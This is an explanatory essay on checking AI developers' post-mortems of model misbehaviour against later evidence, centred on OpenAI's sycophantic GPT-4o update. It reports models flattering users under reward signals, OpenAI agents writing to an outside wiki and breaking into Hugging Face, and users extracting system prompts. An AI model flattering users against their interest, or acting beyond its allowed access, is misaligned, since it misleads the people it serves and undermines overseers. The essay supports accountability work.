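# How well AI developers' post-mortems of model misbehaviour have held up against later evidence

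## What a developer post-mortem is and where model behaviour comes from

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT‑4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. ChatGPT then started to flatter users, endorse their doubts, and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later, and on 2 May it published a long explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's own interest. The episode raises the questions of whether OpenAI chose this behaviour or produced it by accident, and whether outsiders can believe the company's own answer.

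Most public failures of AI systems raise the questions of what a post-mortem is and where model behaviour comes from, because usually only the developer can look inside the system. A post-mortem is the developer's published explanation of a failure, whether a short statement or a full engineering report.

### A form borrowed from software outages

The word "post-mortem" comes from medicine and the courts, where it means the examination of a dead body to find the cause of death. According to O'Reilly's *Postmortems*, software engineers adopted it because some of them think of a running process as alive and a stopped one as dead. They also use plainer names, such as retrospective, incident review and root cause analysis.

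Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter by engineers who run the company's services, gives the standard definition of a post-mortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, what staff did to limit or end it, its root causes, and the steps to prevent a recurrence. Google's teams commonly write one when users see an outage or a decline in service beyond a set threshold, any data is lost, an on-call engineer has to step in, a repair takes too long, or monitoring fails to raise an alarm. Senior engineers then review the draft, checking, among other things, whether the root cause goes deep enough and whether the damage estimate is complete.

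These documents follow a "blameless" practice that Google traces to healthcare and avionics. The writer assumes that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. Kitchen Soap's *Learning from Failure at Etsy* gives a practical reason for this (Etsy (2016) dates the essay's first appearance, on the online marketplace's engineering blog, to 2012). An engineer who expects punishment will hold back the details that explain the failure, and then somebody else will repeat it. Without that threat, engineers, whom the essay calls "the most expert in their own error", will tell colleagues what they did and when, what they saw, and what they had wrongly assumed.

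Assuming good intentions works well inside a company because it encourages employees to be candid, and their colleagues can check the logs and code and correct the account. A public post-mortem makes the same assumption about the company, which is now the author, but most of that correction is lost because readers have no access to the logs. The company's intentions are also often what readers want to know about.

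AI developers have nonetheless adopted the form almost unchanged. When users complained in 2025 that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse, the company opened an entry on its public status page, where it announces outages. The entry, *Model output quality* (Anthropic, 2025), went through the usual stages from "investigating" to "resolved" and closed on 17 September with a link to a technical post-mortem. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog note named after OpenAI's own account, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) compared that account to a good outage post-mortem, except that the fault was in an AI's personality. He had found OpenAI's first, shorter statement thin.

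### The best-informed witness has an interest

A developer can know more about its own failure than anyone else because it holds the training data, server logs, internal test results and the record of who approved a launch. Even so, it does not see everything. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the report behind that status-page entry, explained that the company's privacy rules limit when engineers may read users' conversations, particularly those users have not sent in as feedback. Anthropic's evaluations (the standard tests of a model's quality) had also missed the decline users were describing.

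The developer also has a stake in the answer, because customers, regulators and courts tend to forgive an accident sooner than a deliberate choice. A company can also decide to publish nothing. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that on 5 September 2026 OpenAI acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents, models that act through software tools with little supervision, wrote to outside websites. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had published their findings the day before, having come across roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers and rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks.

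Eleven days after the acknowledgement, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or worrying model behaviour. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, which relays a report by the news site Axios, describes the procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams review it. OpenAI promises to disclose a case within six business days if it is ready and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation; complex cases, especially those involving third parties, can take longer. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures* quotes the company as saying that decisions about AI development need evidence which people outside the companies "can examine for themselves". The deadlines make it harder for OpenAI to stay silent about an incident, but they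 don't supply that evidence, since OpenAI's own staff still investigate the cases.

### Four places a behaviour can come from

Whether an outsider can check a developer's explanation depends a good deal on which part of the system it concerns. A chatbot's answer comes from a trained model, instructions the developer places before the user's message, the software around the model, and the machines that run it. A fault in any of these can look to the user like a change in the model's character.

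Most of a model's habits come from training. In OpenAI's description of the later stages of ChatGPT's training, engineers take a base model that has already learned from a large body of text and train it further on ideal answers written by people or by existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring process rates them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines several of these scores, called reward signals, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and how much users like the answers. The weight of each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

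In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), some of those scores are based on people's judgements. Paid raters compare answers, or users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Because people can't rate millions of answers by hand, developers commonly train a second model to predict what people would prefer and use its predictions as scores. The method rewards answers that people approve of, even when those answers don't serve them well. The April 2025 update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and OpenAI concedes that such feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

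A reward can also have unintended effects. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. The company had offered ChatGPT users a "Nerdy" personality and trained the model with a reward for that style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score an answer with "goblin" or "gremlin" above an answer to the same problem without them. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". During training, the habit also grew in answers without the Nerdy instructions, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI adds that model-written answers can go back into later training data, which can strengthen a habit that was rewarded earlier.

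Users noticed the goblins and could count them, but nobody outside OpenAI could see the reward used in training. To accept OpenAI's explanation, outsiders have to either trust its figures or find the same pattern in a model whose training is open to inspection.

A developer can change the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before the user's message, in minutes and without retraining the model. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Engineers later ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and one test showed that the added line lowered performance by 3%. Anthropic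 withdrew the line four days after release.

Sometimes outsiders can read such instructions. OpenAI's programming tool Codex keeps them in a file on the user's computer, and for GPT‑5.5 the file included an instruction against mentioning goblins. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes a post of 28 April 2026 in which the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick guessed from the prompt that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot. OpenAI published its explanation the next day. If a prompt stays on the company's servers, users can try to get the model to repeat it, though the model may garble or invent the text.

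The harness is the software around a model that manages its prompts, memory, tools and settings. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code so that a session left idle for more than an hour would drop the model's older reasoning once, when the user came back to it. A bug made the software drop older reasoning again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, attributed the problem to the harness rather than the models. Outsiders have a fair chance of finding evidence of a harness fault like this one, because Claude Code runs on the user's machine and a determined user can record what it sends to Anthropic's servers. Anthropic credits people who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples online with making the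 repair possible.

Model behaviour also depends on the inference infrastructure, the hardware and software that run a trained model to produce answers. In August 2025, a wrong setting on some of Anthropic's servers occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that didn't belong in the text, although the model itself had not changed. A user who asked a question in English could have found a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply. Anthropic had three such faults at once, on different machines and at different rates, so users' reports conflicted, with some seeing poor answers and others seeing nothing wrong. Outsiders see only the symptoms of such faults. However, the fault that produced the Thai text did not affect other companies' cloud services that offer Claude, so a user who sent the same prompts to Anthropic and to one of those services might have narrowed down the cause.

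### Accidents, choices and the cases in between

Before a change reaches everyone, a developer can try it in an A/B test, in which some users get the new version, the rest keep the old one, and the company compares the two groups. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Such a test detects only what it measures, so if people enjoy flattery, a more flattering model will score better. A/B tests also make evidence from outside the company harder to interpret, because two people can use the same product on the same day and truthfully describe different behaviour.

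Knowing where a behaviour came from does not establish whether anyone wanted it. Causes fall into four kinds in this respect. In the first, the developer intended the behaviour, as OpenAI intended ChatGPT to sound playful under the Nerdy personality. In the second, the developer foresaw an unwelcome effect and accepted it for the sake of something else. For example, on 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code to cut long delays, although its own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at that setting. It reversed the change on 7 April after complaints. Both kinds count as deliberate design, but a company that says "we did not intend this" may be ruling out only the first.

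The goblins are an example of a third kind, the unforeseen artefact, called a training artefact when it arises in training. The fourth kind is the unauthorised change, in which an employee or intruder alters a live prompt or setting without the company's required approval. This explanation shifts the blame from the company to a person, but it also raises the question of why the company's controls let one person make the change.

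The blameless tradition tends to blur the line between foreseen and unforeseen effects. The Etsy essay quotes the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who says accidents happen because people believe that the event is impossible, that it has nothing to do with what they are doing, or that the result they hope for is well worth the risk. In the third case, people have decided to take a risk they know about. An engineer reviewing an outage may not need to separate that case from the other two, but the distinction is central for a reader who wants to know whether a company accepted a risk on its users' behalf.

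The same incident can therefore be both a bug and the result of a decision. According to OpenAI, it made GPT‑4o sycophantic unintentionally, through a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model for some time, but its launch checks didn't include a test for it. Some of its expert testers said before release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because of good test scores and a favourable A/B test, and later called this the wrong decision.

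The kind of cause can also change over time. OpenAI measured a 175% rise in use of the word "goblin" after the launch of GPT‑5.1 in November 2025 and did not find it especially alarming. GPT‑5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they tested the model in Codex, so OpenAI added the instruction against them to suppress what was by then a known defect. An artefact becomes an accepted effect once somebody at the company recognises it and leaves it in place, so when the company knew matters as much as the technical cause.

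## How to check an official account against later evidence

A post-mortem usually contains several kinds of claim, some of which outsiders can check far more easily than others. For instance, OpenAI's account of the sycophantic update covered dates, technical causes, the company's intentions and its testers' doubts. A single grade for the whole account would hide which of these claims held up. Grading has five steps.

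### From inclusion rule to verdict

The grader sets a rule for which incidents to include before looking at how any of them turned out. An incident qualifies if a model behaved badly in public, its developer published a dated explanation, and enough time has passed for other evidence to appear. Users' logs can appear within hours, while court documents can take years, so the wait needed depends on the claim. Starting from famous scandals would select mostly explanations that later evidence contradicted, because that is often why the scandals became famous. The rule leaves out companies that said nothing, so the results apply only to explanations that developers chose to publish.

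*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of failures in one AI agent system, covers every incident between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that reached live use, continued for a time while all the automated indicators looked healthy, and ended with a full post-mortem. Twenty-two incidents met those conditions.

Second, the grader saves every statement the developer has made about the incident, with its date, and saves it again whenever the developer edits it. Otherwise the developer can quietly correct an error, and the original statement will look more accurate than it was. If the developer admits that an earlier statement was wrong, the admission counts against that statement, since developers have little reason to invent their own mistakes. The grader grades the corrected version separately.

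Third, the grader splits the account into claims:

- A scope claim states what happened, when, and to how many users or requests.
- A mechanism claim states the technical cause.
- A decision claim states what people at the company intended, chose or authorised.
- A prior-knowledge claim states what the company knew, or had heard warnings about, before the incident.
- A repair claim states that the problem is fixed or will not recur.

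Claims about mechanism often need to be split further. The protocol in *When Errors Become Narratives* requires each post-mortem to name a trigger (the outside event that set off the failure), an amplifier (the design flaw that spread it) and a concealer (the gap that kept it hidden). A company can describe the trigger correctly and leave out the concealer, which is often more embarrassing. Some statements are too vague to split. For example, nobody can show that "a small number of users" is false, so the grader should note that the claim can't be disproved instead of guessing at a figure.

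The fourth step is to search separately for independent evidence on each claim, meaning evidence whose content the developer did not produce or select for the public. The grader looks for evidence both for and against the claim and records where they looked.

Finally, each claim gets one of four verdicts, with the reason written beside it. "Confirmed" means independent evidence supports the claim. "Qualified" means the evidence supports it but shows that the company left out or overstated something material. "Contradicted" means the evidence conflicts with the claim, and "untested" means there is no independent evidence either way. Choosing between "qualified" and "contradicted" takes judgement, so it helps to have two people grade the claims separately and compare results. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) used this safeguard on a larger scale, with two of its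 authors independently sorting 874 incidents by type of failure. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems.

### What each kind of evidence can test

To establish why an AI agent misbehaved, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it used, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). Developers hold most of this, and public sources can seldom replace it. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes one study that drew detailed lessons from public reports about a fatal autonomous vehicle crash, but calls that incident unusual. The AI Incident Database has tried to get more information by inviting developers to submit responses, but those would still be the companies' own accounts.

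Outsiders therefore have to work with partial evidence. The table ranks the main kinds roughly by how much weight each deserves on the claims it can test.

| Evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents from court discovery | Who decided what, and what the company knew beforehand | Anything nobody wrote down or the other side did not request |
| Documents and testimony from parliamentary inquiries | Decisions and prior knowledge | Most technical causes |
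| Public code and compiler fixes | Whether a named bug existed, and from when | How many answers the bug affected |
| Outside investigators with access to the company's records | Mechanism and scope | Whatever the access agreement keeps off limits |
| Black-box tests repeated over time | When a behaviour began and ended, and whether a repair worked | Why it happened |
| Published or extracted system prompts | Whether an instruction existed | Who wrote it, and for what purpose |
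| Users' logs | That a behaviour occurred, and when | How common it was |
| Insiders speaking to reporters | Decisions and warnings inside the company | Events outside the insider's own work |
| Incident reports required by law | Whether the company told the regulator what it told the public | Everything, while the reports stay confidential |

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. It comes first in the table because employees usually wrote those documents before the company had a public explanation to defend, and because a court can punish the company for withholding them. Before discovery, a lawsuit supplies only allegations. For instance, California's November 2026 complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control over its agents while telling investigators of more than 80, but IBTimes UK's *California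 Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* notes that the allegations remain unproven.

Parliamentary inquiries can examine the same decisions, but much of their evidence is testimony from executives. An executive who repeats the post-mortem to a committee adds nothing to it unless a member's question or a document reveals something new.

Public code is the best available evidence for some claims about what caused a model's misbehaviour. If a developer blames a bug in an open-source compiler (a program that turns engineers' code into instructions for a chip), anyone can read the fix, see its date and run the faulty version to reproduce the error. That still won't establish how much the bug affected the developer's own product.

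The value of an outside investigation depends on its terms. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine the episode. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that they could look at only 18 days, though OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and that they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed its security failures. Evidence gathered on those terms can help show how far the episode extended and how it happened, but reveals little about what OpenAI knew earlier.

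Anyone can run a black-box test without permission by sending a model the same questions on a schedule and comparing the answers. The test works best if it was already running before the failure, because otherwise there is no baseline. The tester needs to repeat each question many times, because the model's answers can vary, and to use more than one account in case the company is running an A/B test.

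Some copies of a system prompt are better evidence than others. A file on the user's computer, like the one in Codex, is good evidence of the instructions in force. A prompt that the developer chooses to publish after an incident is part of the official account. Text that users extract from the model is stronger evidence if several people get nearly the same wording in separate sessions.

Logs are better evidence than screenshots, which are easy to edit or crop. But even complete logs come from people who noticed something wrong, so they are a poor sample of the product's users.

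Insiders can sometimes reveal what people said before a launch, which no outside test can show, but they take a risk in speaking. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, points out that the whistleblower provisions in the state's 2025 AI law cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of a few very serious kinds of incident, and exclude contractors and external auditors. The provisions probably wouldn't cover an engineer who works on a chatbot's tone.

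### Incident reports that the law requires

Incident reports come last because the company writes them, so they are not independent evidence. They could serve as another dated version of the official account, given to an authority that can impose penalties. So far, they have given outsiders almost nothing to compare with a post-mortem.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models, the ones trained with the most computing power. Under the statute, as reproduced by the legal site Counsel Stack, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must give the date, the reasons the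 incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model, but the law does not require it to state a cause.

Few of the failures that lead to public post-mortems would meet the definition. It covers access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) that leads to death, injury or property damage; loss of control that causes death or injury; and harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over a billion dollars in damage. According to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026), the only trigger that doesn't depend on confirmed harm is a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls. A chatbot that flatters its users meets none of these criteria. According to Mission Local, a state official told legislators in August 2026 that even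 the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI has since called for a stronger law (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

California's reports are also confidential. The public can't obtain them through records requests, and according to the news site CalMatters (2025), even the copies sent to legislators and the governor may contain redactions. The Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary, but the information in it will be anonymised and aggregated, so it would be very hard to match to any particular post-mortem. The state's register of agency reports lists the first summary as due on 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*).

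New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect the same day. According to a summary by the insurance publisher IRMI, reports must include the same four items as in California, but a developer has only 72 hours to file from when it determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. These reports are also exempt from disclosure, and the first anonymised annual report is due in 2028. Illinois's law, as described in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, will add independent audits of safety compliance from the start of 2027, which may be more useful to outsiders.

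The European Union comes closest to requiring a real post-mortem. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can comply. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists what a report should contain, including the chain of events, the available evidence, and a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed. The shortest deadline is two days, for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, which has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026.

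Even so, the EU's duty mostly applies only after harm has occurred, and Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* says the Code leaves the reporting criteria open. Many other governments impose no such duty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), which excludes the United States and China, has 105 entries on serious-incident reporting, 78 of which record that a rule is absent.

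### Evidence that looks stronger than it is

Employees often repeat what the company's own investigation concluded. If five engineers tell a reporter that a bug caused the failure, but all five learned this from the same internal review, there is only one source. Each engineer's testimony is separate evidence only for what that engineer saw or did, so it helps to ask any insider how they know what they claim.

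A news article that only paraphrases a post-mortem doesn't corroborate it, however reputable the outlet, and neither do ten such articles. An article adds corroboration only if the reporter found a supporting fact that the company didn't supply. Tracing each article back to its sources is tedious but usually shows whether the reporter did.

Users often ask the model itself what happened. A model's statement about its instructions is weak evidence because the model may have invented it, and its explanation of its own training is weaker still. The model can't look up the company's records, and its answer may draw on news coverage of the incident.

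Even a sound laboratory experiment can be mistaken for proof of what caused a particular incident. If researchers trained an open model with a reward like the one OpenAI blamed for its models' habit of mentioning goblins, and the open model began to write about goblins too, OpenAI's explanation would become more plausible. But the experiment would not show that this reward had caused the habit in OpenAI's models. That would take evidence connecting the reward to the incident itself, such as evidence that the behaviour began on the day of the change and affected only the users who received it.

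Companies in a hurry often change several things at once. If the misbehaviour then stops, that supports their claim to have fixed it, but it may not support their explanation of what caused it.

A company's statement about its intentions often goes undisputed because nobody outside the company could dispute it. Such a claim remains untested however many years pass. Calling it untested does not imply that the company lied.

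### How reliable companies' accounts are in other fields

No published study appears to have graded AI developers' post-mortems against later evidence. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent. The existing studies it cites cover related questions: recurring types of harm, gaps between the risks developers assumed and the effects that followed, and patterns of accountability.

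Data breaches are a useful comparison because a company whose customer records leak also has to explain its own failure, has a stake in the answer and may know little at first. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an American nonprofit, collects the breach notifications that state and federal agencies publish and groups those that concern the same breach. Its *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026) drew on 8,019 filings covering 4,080 breaches.

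Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's next report, the *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report*, found that filings gave no identifiable cause for 665 breaches in the first half of 2026, or 33.8% of the total, up from 22.6% in 2022. The organisation attributes the figure largely to agencies, more of which now post a summary table without the company's letter. A gap in the public record may therefore come from the regulator rather than the company.

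The evidence is thinner on whether first estimates of a breach's size hold up. Nextgov's *Yahoo and Equifax Just Proved that You Can Never Trust the First* (2017) charted first and later counts for some of the largest breaches of the preceding years and described a pattern of companies announcing one number and then raising it. More recently, SecurityWeek reports, the insurance administrator Landmark Admin more than doubled its estimate, to about 1.6 million people, and Young Consulting raised its own from 954,177 to 1,020,108. But journalists notice revisions, especially dramatic ones, and some revisions are downward. In 2015 the telecoms company TalkTalk announced that an attack had exposed significantly less data than it first suspected (the blogger Dissent, *UK: TalkTalk update on breach lowers estimate of number impacted*, 2015).

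The larger dataset can't show how often first counts are too low, because Privacy Rights Clearinghouse uses the highest number when filings about one breach disagree. This is sensible for measuring harm but hides the revisions. It also isn't clear how well the comparison with data breaches applies to AI. Investigators can usually get a clearer count of the people in a stolen database over time, but outsiders may never learn why a company launched a model unless somebody produces a document.

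### An invented example

A hypothetical company, Larkfield, has an assistant called Wren that starts recommending Larkfield's own hotel-booking service to people who asked for a neutral comparison. On 9 March, Larkfield posts a statement saying that a faulty update to the system prompt made Wren recommend the service in under 1% of travel answers from 3 to 6 March. The company also says that it did not intend this, learned of it from users on 6 March, and has fixed it. On 20 March, someone at Larkfield changes "under 1%" in the statement to "about 4%".

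A grader takes up the case a year later. The incident qualifies because the behaviour was public, the explanation has a date, and other evidence has had time to appear. The grader saves both versions of the statement, splits it into its claims and starts searching for evidence.

A university group sent Wren the same 500 travel questions every day from January to the end of June. The recommendations appeared in about 30 of the answers (6%) a day from 1 March and stopped on 7 March. The 1 March start contradicts Larkfield's scope claim about when the problem began. The 6% rate doesn't establish how many answers were affected overall, because the group's questions may not be typical. Larkfield's own correction contradicts its original figure for that total, and the corrected figure remains untested. The group saw no further recommendations after they stopped, which confirms that the repair held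 through the end of June.

Four users separately extracted Wren's system prompt on 2 March. Their copies nearly match, and each contains a line telling Wren to mention Larkfield's services where relevant. The line was gone by 7 March. This supports Larkfield's claim that the prompt was the cause, but the mechanism claim is qualified because calling the prompt "faulty" leaves out that the line told Wren to do exactly this.

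A newspaper has also published a tester's bug report, dated 27 February, that describes the recommendations. The bug report contradicts the claim that Larkfield learned of the problem on 6 March.

It is harder to establish whether Larkfield intended the behaviour. Three employees told the newspaper that it was an honest mistake, but all three had learned this from the internal review. The prompt shows that somebody wrote the instruction, perhaps for a small trial, but not that anyone approved it for every user. The grader therefore marks the decision claim untested. Two years later, a lawsuit reveals an email of 28 February in which a product manager who had read the bug report approves the line for all users. The grader changes the verdict to contradicted and records the date of the change.

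## OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI explained the GPT‑4o update twice, briefly on 29 April 2025 and at length on 2 May. Its employees have since told reporters a lot about the same events, so outsiders can check more of this account than of most post-mortems.

### The rollout, the patch and the two posts

According to OpenAI's timeline, the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

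Users' complaints fit those dates. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) reproduces a 27 April post in which a user calls the new GPT‑4o "the most misaligned model released to date by anyone". Others baited the model for fun. Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, describes one who asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. ChatGPT replied that they "might actually be closer to that than you realize".

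There is also outside evidence for the Sunday-night patch. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator got ChatGPT to reveal its system prompt before and after the change, and The Algorithmic Bridge published the differences. The old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking", while the new one told it to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Fortune (2025) also reported the old wording but took it from Pliny's post, so the two articles amount to one source. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI researcher, also announced the new prompt at the time.

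Neither of OpenAI's posts lists the old instruction to match the user's mood among the causes of the flattery. It may have contributed, since a model that follows it will sound excited when the user does. But Pliny's copies of the system prompt don't show when OpenAI first used that instruction, and an instruction not to flatter could reduce flattery whatever its cause.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. As a result, the model gave answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". The post did not mention OpenAI's testers, launch checks or decision to release the update.

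Three days later, OpenAI covered all of these. It also explained that its safety evaluations could block a release, but that they mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. It had been using its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block releases.

The two posts differ slightly on how new the cause was. On 29 April OpenAI said it routinely used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach its models. On 2 May it said that the update had "introduced an additional reward signal" based on those ratings. Both statements can be true, because a company can use ratings in training in more than one way. However, the 2 May account makes the failure look more like a one-off.

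The longer post also contains a small claim that was already wrong when OpenAI published it. OpenAI said that it had expected the update to be subtle and so "didn't proactively announce it". But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote "We updated GPT-4o today!" on X on the day of the release, and said the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. OpenAI may have meant that it published no formal announcement, but a chief executive's post to a mass audience is an announcement in the ordinary sense.

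### How approval could outweigh honesty

OpenAI combines several scores in reinforcement learning, and one of them, which it calls its primary reward signal, had been "holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI believes that the new score based on users' ratings, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened this signal's influence, so that training pushed the model towards agreeing with users.

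This can happen without anyone reducing the primary reward's weight. Suppose that the primary reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering answer 0.6, while the ratings reward gives them 0.4 and 0.9. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI published no weights.) If engineers add the ratings reward with a weight of *w*, the honest answer scores 0.8 + 0.4*w* and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.9*w*. The honest answer scores higher as long as *w* is below 0.4. Above that, the flattering answer scores higher and training makes flattery more likely, even though the primary reward still scores the honest answer 0.2 higher.

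In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter on language models, infers from OpenAI's post that the company trained a separate model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Such models usually learn from pairs of answers, whereas each thumbs rating applies to a single answer. He thinks the resulting reward was probably too easy to over-optimise, meaning that GPT‑4o could raise its score without giving better answers.

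Lambert also quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. ChatGPT users do both when they rate a response thumbs up or down, so a user who shares a business plan may reward praise for it, while a paid rater has little reason to enjoy praise for a stranger's plan.

OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that each of the changes "may have played a part". It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that this happened broadly. It also published no results from retraining the model without the ratings reward to see whether the sycophancy went away. Such a tentative account was reasonable a week after the failure, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a firmer one since.

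### What employees told the newspapers

The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, November 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. It reports that engineers working on the update made many versions of GPT‑4o, chose the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests, and tried those on some users. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

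HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. According to a member of the team, Model Behavior said that HH felt off, that it tried too hard to prolong conversations and that it praised users extravagantly. Three employees said that the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. But when the time came to decide, the reporters write, "performance metrics won out over vibes". After the backlash, OpenAI went back to GG, the version it had released in late March.

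Much of what the employees say supports OpenAI's post. Like the post, they describe good test results, unease among expert testers and the lack of a test for sycophancy. The reporters add that work on such a test was under way and that Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The Times's account of the technical cause describes what OpenAI's own review concluded, so it doesn't independently confirm OpenAI's post. The newspaper reports that on the Monday of the rollback, OpenAI's teams examined the ingredients of HH and "discovered the culprit": they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked. If anything, this version is less careful than the post, because it names a single culprit where OpenAI suspected a combination of changes.

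The Wall Street Journal has better evidence on training. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, describe a method that OpenAI called "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. ChatGPT showed users two answers side by side, millions of times a day, and engineers trained GPT‑4o on the users' preferences. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science or reasoning, but people liked the model. Its success led engineers to keep relying on these preferences in later updates, although some staff warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

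People involved in the training described LUPO to the Journal, so their accounts are of their own work, not the findings of a later review. Their evidence makes it much more likely that user approval strongly influenced GPT‑4o. But it concerns side-by-side comparisons, not thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it can't show that the reward added in April was the deciding factor. It also suggests that the problem began well before April.

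### Three statements compared with the reporting

OpenAI said that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT‑4o "for a while", but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing" because some of its testers were more concerned about tone and style. The Times's report of a Slack channel about sycophancy casts doubt on the claim about testing but does not disprove it. The Times mentions the channel before the launch decision but does not date it, and does not report that anyone used the word "sycophancy" in a test result or raised it with the people who approved the release. The channel may have been part of the discussions that OpenAI acknowledged.

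The claim is therefore qualified. It may be literally true of the formal testing, but it doesn't disclose that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone was discussing sycophancy by name. A message sent before 24 April from that channel to whoever approved the launch would contradict the claim.

Summaries of the episode have blurred this point, sometimes against OpenAI and sometimes in its favour. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says the team warned against the release, which is more than the Times reported. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a summary of OpenAI's post, is more favourable to the company than the post itself. It states that testers "had been told to focus on tone and style", whereas OpenAI said only that some of them were more concerned about those things.

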